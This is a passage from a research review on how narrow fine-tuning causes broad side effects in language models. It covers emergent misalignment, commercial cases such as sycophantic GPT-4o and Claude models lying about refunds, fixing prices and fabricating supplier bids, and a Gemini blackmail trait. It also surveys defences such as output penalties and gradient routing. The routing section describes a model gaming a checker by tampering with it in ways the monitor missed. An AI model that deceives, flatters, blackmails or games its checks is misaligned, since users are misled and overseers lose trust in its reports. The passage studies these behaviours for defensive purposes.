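| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The most constrained update had the broadest effect on the model's behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update can't easily build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing character who would write it, while a less constrained update builds the skill directly. The contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning held up over four runs of each, but this explanation is more tentative.

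Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. Training all the weights on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers had misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, using what Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning. Smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank. Still, a developer who trains on marked spans with a low-rank update to save money can't assume that the smaller update will have narrower effects.

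Two interventions suggest that the persona direction helps cause the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its first round of training. That model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added instead. Removing the direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no real difference. About half of the misalignment remained, so this direction doesn't account for all of it.

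A third intervention had a result similar to the last row in the steering example. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona vector, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length did not increase them. Steering a model away from dishonesty during training might therefore make it less honest.

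They also found that different kinds of harmful training data mostly produce different misaligned personas. They extracted directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for directions that all activations tend to share, they found cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.27 between these directions. Repeating the insecure-code training gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the low similarities between datasets.

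### Rival explanations

A trait could also spread because of feature geometry, without the model having anything like a character. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. If the directions for insecure code and general harmfulness overlap, strengthening the first also strengthens the second, just as with overlapping gradients. Minegishi and colleagues proposed this account in 2026 and found that the closeness of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

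Narrow fine-tuning may also have broad effects because prompts overlap in the model's activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts alone, without responses. Using 128 directions that summarized the shifts on training prompts, they closely reconstructed the shifts on test prompts, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9. At a middle layer, a prompt's overlap with the training prompts before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. They studied three combinations of model and data, all with LoRA.

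Prompt overlap could explain which situations the training affects, but not how the model behaves in them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the direction of the change to the training responses, so a persona could still be part of the explanation.

Misalignment might also just be part of learning the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that models that fit the narrow data better usually became more misaligned. They tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find one that let a model learn the narrow data without becoming broadly misaligned. On 320 questions about harm, no schedule scored more than about two points out of 100 better than another unless its model had also learned the narrow data less well.

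Another explanation for broad misalignment is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far fine-tuning moved chat models back towards their state before chat training. All the fine-tuned models moved back by similar amounts, including those trained on secure code, which stayed well behaved. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved models towards the persona. Erosion alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, at least in these models.

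### Observations that would separate the accounts

Steering experiments can't show whether traits move together because of a persona or because of feature geometry. If adding a direction makes a model malicious, the direction could represent a malicious character or a general feature for harm that happens to lie close to the training data. Researchers would need to test cases where the two explanations predict different results, and measure the geometry before training so that they couldn't choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

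If two traits usually go together in people but have unrelated directions in the network, the persona hypothesis predicts that training one will shift the other, while the geometry predicts that it won't. The predictions are reversed for traits that rarely occur in the same person but have neighbouring directions. Praise and agreement look like a good pair for testing the first case, since people who flatter also tend to agree too readily, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two have nearly independent directions.

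If fine-tuning changes who the Assistant is, the change should appear whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues found that harmful answers became rarer on prompts less similar to the training prompts, which counts against the simplest form of that idea. A persona that only some prompts bring out would fit the finding, but to test this, researchers would have to say beforehand which prompts those are.

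Drake and Eberstadt tried this kind of prediction. For each of four datasets, they measured how much movement along its persona direction affected the training loss of a fully fine-tuned model. The effect was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. Rates of misaligned answers rose in the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. How explicitly harmful the data looked did not predict the order. Four datasets in one model family are too few to rely on, and Drake and Eberstadt call the method tentative.

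The most useful experiment on marked spans would train two copies of a model with a penalty on the same flattering sentence, marked by a reviewer. The sentence would follow ordinary plans in one copy's training data and excellent plans in the other's. The model's activations for the two sets of plans should overlap equally with those for the test prompts. A third copy, trained on neutral data, would show how much the traits drift without the penalty. If the persona hypothesis is right, the copy trained on excellent plans should become much colder towards upset users than the copy trained on ordinary ones.

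## Cases from deployed models

Developers seldom publish controlled experiments of this kind on the models they sell, but occasionally one explains how a piece of training changed something it wasn't supposed to change. These accounts concern models that the public uses, and some of the side effects were strong enough for users to notice unprompted. The accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments because developers disclose only part of what they did and rarely report training a second copy without the suspect component. Developers also write about the failures that people remember, and have little reason to report a targeted fix that worked and changed nothing else. These cases can therefore show that spillover happens in commercial training, but not how often.

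### A reward for one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of ChatGPT. One of the personalities users could choose for the chatbot, "Nerdy", came with a standing instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded responses that suited this personality, but only when the Nerdy instruction was present. The reward was therefore localized to one situation, though not to particular words.

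After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI found the connection to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures had increased further. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

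The researchers then compared outputs the model had written for the same task during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors happened to accompany it, much as warmth accompanies flattery in the sentence the reviewer marked.

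This explains why the Nerdy personality talked about goblins, but OpenAI also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction. As an invented example, suppose that mentions quadrupled in both conditions, from 2% to 8% of Nerdy responses and from 0.025% to 0.1% of the others. Few readers would notice the second change, but the training formulas act on log-probability, where the two changes are almost equal, at about 1.4 each. Although the reward was restricted to the Nerdy condition, the habit stayed rare elsewhere only because it was rare there to begin with.

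OpenAI's result could be consistent with *STEPS*, in which guidance on marked tokens shifted unmarked tokens about 170 times less than marked ones. Wang and colleagues measured changes to other words in the same kind of text, while OpenAI measured changes to the same words in other situations. A change could easily be mostly limited to the marked words and still appear wherever a model might use them.

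OpenAI describes a second route by which the habit could spread, a feedback loop through reused training data:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
3. The model therefore writes the tic more often.
4. Developers use the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on those examples makes the tic more likely still.

The fourth step removes any localization the reward had, because supervised fine-tuning reinforces every token of an example, regardless of why the model wrote it. A developer who later used the trained model's replies as fine-tuning examples would also lose the localization from the reviewer's marks, because the replies don't include them.

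A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even outside the Nerdy personality, with which GPT-5.5 never launched.

OpenAI has good but circumstantial evidence that the goblin habit transferred from the Nerdy training. It doesn't report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the spread came through shared weights and how much through reused data. The side effect was also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count uses of the word "goblin". If the same reward had made ChatGPT slightly less candid, searching for a particular word wouldn't have revealed the change.

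OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI then added an instruction not to mention the creatures to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. The instruction reduces the habit only in Codex and doesn't change the model's weights.

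### Business skills and dishonesty in Claude

Claude Opus 4.7 received training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which behaved better but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents.

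The disclosure is a few sentences in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by Andon Labs. In the simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. The table lists the two models' balances with some other results from the system card. The attacks are prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads while it works. These rates are for models that reason before acting and have no extra safeguards.

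| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers about deliberately misleading code | 25% | 0% |
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful attacks, coding, single attempts | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful attacks, computer use, single attempts | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful attacks, web browsing, single attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

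Opus 4.8's honesty improved most in its reports on its own work. When asked to summarize a coding session that had partly failed, it left out important problems only 3.7% of the time. Anthropic said at launch that it was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Overconfident answers to questions about an unfamiliar command-line tool became more than ten times rarer. Other kinds of honesty barely changed. When a developer had given it a human persona, Opus 4.8 admitted to being an AI in 97% of cases, about the same as Opus 4.7, and its margin of right over wrong answers on factual questions did not change significantly.

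None of these figures isolates the effect of removing the training, because the two models differ in other ways that Anthropic doesn't list. It is also unclear whether the dishonesty counts as spillover. Andon Labs had previously caught Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models forming price cartels and lying about having paid refunds. Lying can be profitable in a business simulation, so a model trained to succeed in business might learn it as part of the skill. The dishonesty would then be a bad way of performing the target behaviour rather than spillover. If the training also made Opus 4.7 less honest about its code, that would be the kind of spillover the reviewer should worry about, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

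Another reason for caution about the honesty figures is that Opus 4.8 readily told Anthropic's fully simulated tests apart from real use, and in training it sometimes speculated about what a grader would check. But when researchers tried suppressing its internal signs of recognizing a test, its behaviour changed only modestly, so test recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

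The drawbacks of removing the training are easier to see. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Of the earlier models' misconduct, only price-fixing remained, and it was less frequent. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed worried about being punished, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had talked about integrity. It is therefore doubtful that leaving out the training restored the older model's reasons for behaving well.

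Some of the lost income was unrelated to scams. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. At maximum effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that this filled its memory and forced it to keep compressing its notes. It finished 73% behind Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, but only 27% behind at high effort. The 27% gap is probably a fairer estimate of the removal's effect, though it may also reflect other differences between the models.

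In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi strongly suspects that the removal also explains why the model became easier to attack with hidden instructions. This is plausible, since a model with less practice against hostile agents might be more trusting in general. Anthropic interprets the coding results differently. It considers Opus 4.8 a better trade-off because the model less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. Resistance also did not fall in the browsing tests, but those attacks were developed against Opus 4.7, so the results may overstate Opus 4.8's resistance.

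Later Claude models fit the idea that business success and deception are hard to separate. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in the next model, which told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance while fabricating supplier bids. Anthropic had said it was working on business training that would keep the model honest. It isn't public whether these models received that training, so the pattern could have other causes.

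The Opus 4.8 results also include an apparent overshoot. One social bias benchmark consists of questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Other passages do contain the answer. thezvi points out that Opus 4.8 was right 99.9% of the time on the first kind, while accuracy on the second kind fell from 88% for Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Opus 4.7 and 72% for Opus 4.8. The newer models more often answered that they couldn't determine the answer, even though it was in the text. Nobody has shown which training caused this, but it resembles the third result in the flattery case, the loss of deserved praise.

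### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known failure of this sort was the GPT-4o update it released on April 25, 2025, which did not involve localized feedback. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to accounts OpenAI published over the following week, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

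The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which users click to rate a whole response without giving a reason. OpenAI thought that this signal, which can favour agreeable answers, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also listed other changes in the update, including changes to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

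Finer feedback might not have prevented the flattery. A thumbs-up on the reply about the business plan would reward the five criticisms and the flattery together, but users who like flattery might well highlight the flattering sentence as the part they enjoyed. Training on that highlight would reinforce the flattery more efficiently than training on a thumbs-up for the whole reply. The problem was at least partly what users approved of, and marking smaller units doesn't change that. Compared with the goblins, the episode shows only that broad feedback can have broad effects too. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether granularity made either one better or worse.

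### Why filtering out bad examples often fails

OpenAI dealt with the goblins partly by filtering its training data. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often works surprisingly poorly, even though removing only the examples that show the fault looks like the most local repair available. This matters to the company because its *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

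The researchers studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and that some other models lacked:

- Negative emotion, which they measured by telling the model repeatedly that it was wrong and having another model rate its distress.
- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test was to summarize 800 documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a highly contrived scenario where the model has the opportunity.

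To find the source of these traits, the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model without the traits. They changed only the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the teacher was a later Gemini model, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data, where two other models had written them. Answers from Kimi and GLM gave the same kind of result, and the trained model's scores tended to follow its teacher's.

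Negative emotion, by contrast, declined when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts and hardly depended on the teacher. It may therefore come from the prompts in Gemini's usual training data, or from answers that only those prompts elicit.

The researchers then tried to find which answers carried the other two traits. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. They varied the answers to these prompts separately from the rest.

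| Answers to the small set of prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Between 5% and 8% of the examples were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them was enough to remove it. Dropping them without replacement had almost no effect. Google DeepMind describes the trait as leaking in from adjacent behaviour to fill the gap.

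Dropping an example stops it from training the model towards the trait, but doesn't train the model towards anything else. The model then extrapolates from the other 9,000 or so answers, which all come from a teacher with the trait. A replacement answer shows it a different behaviour to learn. This suggests that the reviewer would reduce flattery more by replacing flattering openings in the training data with ones that don't flatter than by deleting them.

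But the replacement answers came from other models with their own traits, so switching teachers swaps one set of traits for another. The researchers measured only three traits.

The researchers considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering and could rule out only the simpler ones. They count the results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student started from different weights, although that doesn't always prevent such transfer. A single underlying "Gemini-ness" is also unlikely, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes. The remaining explanations include a persona that the model infers from all of its training data, and ordinary generalization from examples too mild for a filter to catch. When the researchers mixed the two teachers' answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they take as mild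 support for the persona explanation.

Blackmail was the less predictable trait. Training on Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about possibly unsafe requests, less than 1% of the data, made blackmail more common. The researchers suspect that Gemini resorts to blackmail because it tends to play along with a role. The examples responsible may therefore contain nothing that looks like blackmail, in which case a filter that searches for blackmail would miss them.

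These experiments are better controlled than those in the other cases, and they use a commercial model and realistic training data. However, the training runs were small, the results were reported informally, and the researchers chose the subsets by guessing what might matter. Olmo is a poor benchmark for blackmail because it almost never notices the opportunity. Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other versions, and was the least likely to act on it after noticing. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

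Creature words such as "goblin" are much easier to find in training data than an inclination to role-play, and OpenAI removed both the examples containing them and the reward that encouraged them. But if the remaining data came from models with the same playful style, the next model may still learn a different habit from it.

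## Restricting the update so that less else changes

Developers can keep the training data as it is, rather than filter or replace examples, and restrict what each training step may change. Keeping the weights near their original values isn't enough, because a small change to them can still change other behaviour a lot. Most methods instead restrict the model's outputs, suppress a concept in its activations, or control which weights each example updates.

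### A penalty on changed outputs

The most common restriction adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's probabilities depart from those of a frozen copy:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $P$ is the set of prompts on which developers compare the two models. The KL term is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model opened its replies with praise 80% of the time and the trained model does so 50% of the time, the term is about 0.22.

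Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same kind of penalty, with strength $\beta$. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the best possible solution for a reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Responses that earn the same reward keep their relative odds. In the earlier example of four openings, suppose the flattering wording A earns −1 and the other three earn 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. A falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and its flattering paraphrase B rises from 0.30 to 0.53. A model that reached this solution would avoid the squeezing effect, but the penalty would have preserved the flattery in B, which the feedback did not mark, along with the other two openings.

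The penalty is computed only on prompts in $P$, so the choice of $P$ determines which behaviour it directly protects. If $P$ is the training prompts, the intended change counts as drift, and behaviour elsewhere is protected only indirectly, through the shared weights. For example, a penalty on business plans would work against the correction the reviewer wants and would not directly protect honesty about tax forms. If $P$ is a separate set of prompts, the penalty limits changes on those prompts without penalizing the intended change, much like the added terms in C3PO.

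### Four defences and four tests

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared restrictions that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples of one kind at a time. They tried four main defences:

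- An output penalty, which they computed on the training examples themselves.
- LDIFS, a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on those examples.
- Preventative steering, which adds an "evil" persona vector during training.
- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary, well-behaved examples, here equal to 5% of the data.

A good defence had to prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow lesson, let it learn harmless tasks, and keep its answers coherent. The model had to be able to learn even harmful medical advice, because the advice stands in for any behaviour that a customer might want to train.

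The table shows the smaller model's results, in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The first two columns come from general questions and the third from held-out questions on the training subject.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Output penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
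| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The output penalty and steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also learned much less of the narrow lesson. LDIFS changed neither, so at the strengths they tried it was probably too weak to restrict anything. (The paper also covers inoculation prompting, which reduced the smaller model's broad misalignment by only a third to a half.)

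Interleaving preserved the lesson. To select the examples in the last row, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well aligned and deliberately misaligned models predict each candidate answer:

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer. Many high-scoring answers were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the trained model less coherent. The misaligned models had never trained on the dataset under test, so the defence can be prepared without knowing the customer's data, as long as the reviewer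 knows what kind of bad character to guard against. For example, to prevent coldness in this way, the reviewer would first have to train a cold model.

Varying the strength of the output penalty shows how it trades the two effects against each other:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code: broad misalignment | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
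| Insecure code: narrow lesson | 51.6% | 52.5% | 50.2% | 25.7% | 7.5% |
| Medical advice: broad misalignment | 19.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical advice: narrow lesson | 51.7% | 53.4% | 52.5% | 35.8% | 6.6% |

With insecure code, a penalty strength of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and almost none of the lesson, so the penalty did more than weaken the training. With medical advice, the same strength left half of the misalignment in place, and the next strength up removed much of the lesson too. A developer would have to tune the strength for each dataset while measuring the side effect, which is possible only for side effects they already test for.

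On harmless tasks, the output penalty failed most clearly on arithmetic with redefined symbols, where for example + means multiply and 4 + 2 is 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of these problems right. With the penalty, it never got above 1%, no better than before training. But the penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty would interfere with everyday customization.

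In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66% to 91% without any defence and to 88% with a mild output penalty. Interleaving did no harm, but steering with the evil vector at full strength lowered the score to 38%. Steering may have done so much more damage here than in supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write its own solutions while the vector is active.

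The ranking is less clear for the 32-billion-parameter model. Without a defence, 30.3% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. Selected examples reduced this to 4.5% and random ones to 5.2%, so selection made little difference. Steering again nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also cut the rate of the intended narrow behaviour from 44.4% to 13.1%. Most of the figures come from single training runs. The general questions are the eight that the discoverers of emergent misalignment had picked for their striking answers, and each was asked in three formats.

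An output penalty may also work only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment became general after a little further training without the penalty. According to Soligo and colleagues, a model needs a smaller weight change to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain. If so, a penalty on weight movement could favour the broader change.

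### Holding back a concept

Developers who know which side effect they want to prevent can act on the concept itself. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept's direction from the model's activations throughout training. If $v$ is a direction of length one, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1) both become (0, 1). Strengthening the concept at that point in the network therefore doesn't improve the fit to the training examples, so the model has to fit them in some other way. After training, developers stop removing the direction. The projection that eliminated broad misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a direction in this way. Preventative steering achieves the same end by adding the concept during training instead of removing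 it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead, which leaves the concept available but stops it from growing. They first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters broadly misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. Using a sparse autoencoder, they then looked for features that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and repair the misaligned one when weakened. For a feature $k$ that increases with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

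$$\max\left(0,\; z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation. If the original activation is 1, a rise to 3 costs 4 and a fall to 0.5 costs nothing. For features that decrease with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

On average across six domains of bad advice or flawed code, applying the penalty during training reduced broad misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow lesson by 4%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The penalty always used features from the financial advice, so features found in one domain can apparently be reused in others.

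However, the misalignment came back when training continued long enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to use other features or layers for the same purpose. Similarly, when a reviewer penalizes one flattering phrase, a model can replace it with another, but here the substitute is inside the network and can't be found by reading the text.

Bhalla and colleagues tested several restrictions on traits closer to flattery. They taught a Llama model habits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and conflict avoidance by altering the responses to 5% of the prompts in its fine-tuning and preference data. During preference optimization, they tried steering, inoculation prompting, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and dropping the tokens that expressed the trait. Each could reduce the habits substantially, but dropping tokens was less reliable for broad,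 diffuse traits. Few results bear directly on granularity and character, but this one suggests that when a trait runs through a whole response, the tokens that most obviously express it don't contain all of the training signal for it.

### Giving unwanted lessons their own weights

Gradient routing lets the model learn something unwanted but controls which weights learn it, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the data. Suppose a marked token has gradient (0.6, 0.8) in the two-weight model and its mask is (0, 1). Training then uses (0, 0.8), so only the second weight changes. Unmarked tokens update both weights as usual. After training, developers set the second weight to zero.

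In one experiment, a language model was trained from scratch with only the word "California" routed to a single coordinate of its activations. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. The researchers call this absorption. Once some weights specialize in a subject, the model also uses them for related text, so later learning about the subject tends to accumulate there. Absorption depends on the effects of narrow training spreading, and the method uses this by choosing where they spread.

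Deleting the weights that received routed updates can also remove too much. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates from 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "genome", to particular weights and then deleted those weights. This at first damaged predictions of ordinary web text about as badly as predictions of hazardous biology text. They then retrained the model briefly on web text and two biology examples. Afterwards, its loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology text, but only 0.032 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the deletion had also damaged predictions of other words in the biology text.

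Later versions do less damage to the rest of the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Training on the remaining subjects was 6% less efficient, and relearning the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In one test on an 800-million-parameter model, only half of the data had labels. When the labelled examples were filtered out, the model had as much knowledge of the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model has after 85% of its training, compared with 60% when removable modules were used.

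These experiments removed knowledge, whereas the reviewer wants to remove a manner of speaking. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They add two sets of new weights to a model, one to keep and one to delete, and train it with a flawed reward that the model can also earn by cheating. A monitor flags some of the cheating. Flagged responses keep their reward but update only the weights that will be deleted.

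One of their small tests resembles the flattery problem. A model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and its answers get a higher reward if they contain "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model learned to write that a banana is indeed yellow. This is the first of the four results in the flattery case, in which the wording changes but the habit stays. Routing reduced the use of "indeed" as well, even though the monitor missed it.

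In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the code that checked its answers. The monitor recognized only one kind of tampering. With a penalty, the model stopped using that kind and used another in about 26% of its responses. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With routing, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero once the researchers deleted the extra weights, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Routing helps partly because it leaves the reward for the detected kind of tampering in place, so training puts less pressure on the model to find another.

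Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail in this way, and they don't know how common such settings are. Routing often left the model worse at its intended task than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills had ended up in the deleted weights. Routing also seemed to overshoot in a test with a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recorded programming sessions. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did so about 30% of the time before fine-tuning, and about as often after fine-tuning on perfectly filtered data. The routed model never cheated. Ward and colleagues point out that this may be undesirable, since the model was no longer following instructions.

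A reviewer's marks could serve as labels for routing, because Cloud and colleagues already route individual tokens. But deleting the new weights mainly removes what training put there, and an existing chatbot's tendency to flatter is in its original weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to relocate hazardous knowledge that a model already has. The method works on models made of many small expert networks. It trains them on general text with the removable experts switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. Nobody seems to have tried this with flattery. Absorption would also be a risk, since deserved praise may be closely related to flattery and could be removed with it.

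### What someone has to list beforehand

All of these methods need information that a highlight on a sentence doesn't contain.

| Method | What developers must supply | What this could protect in the flattery case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output penalty | A set of prompts | Replies to those prompts, including any flattery in them |
| Selected interleaving | Good examples and a model with the unwanted character | Warmth, if someone has trained a cold model |
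| Removing or blocking a concept | A direction or features for the side effect | Warmth, if someone has looked for coldness |
| Gradient routing | Labels on some of the unwanted data | Whatever the model learned outside the deleted weights |

Protecting one behaviour can shift the damage to another. For example, the gradients in the two-weight model could be (1, 0) for the flattering sentence, (0.6, 0.8) for comforting an upset user, and (0, −1) for admitting a mistake about a tax form. The reviewer wants to lower the flattering sentence's log-probability by 1.

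| Step | Flattering sentence | Comforting a user | Admitting a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted, (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| With comfort protected, (−1, 0.75) | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The restricted step looks perfect in tests of flattery and comfort alone, but it makes the model less likely to admit a mistake, which the unrestricted step did not. With only two weights, no other step satisfies both requirements. A real network has many such steps, but the shortest still combines the gradients of the target and the protected behaviour, so it can affect behaviours that don't overlap with the target at all. Protecting honesty as well would prevent this particular side effect, but only if someone had thought to include it.

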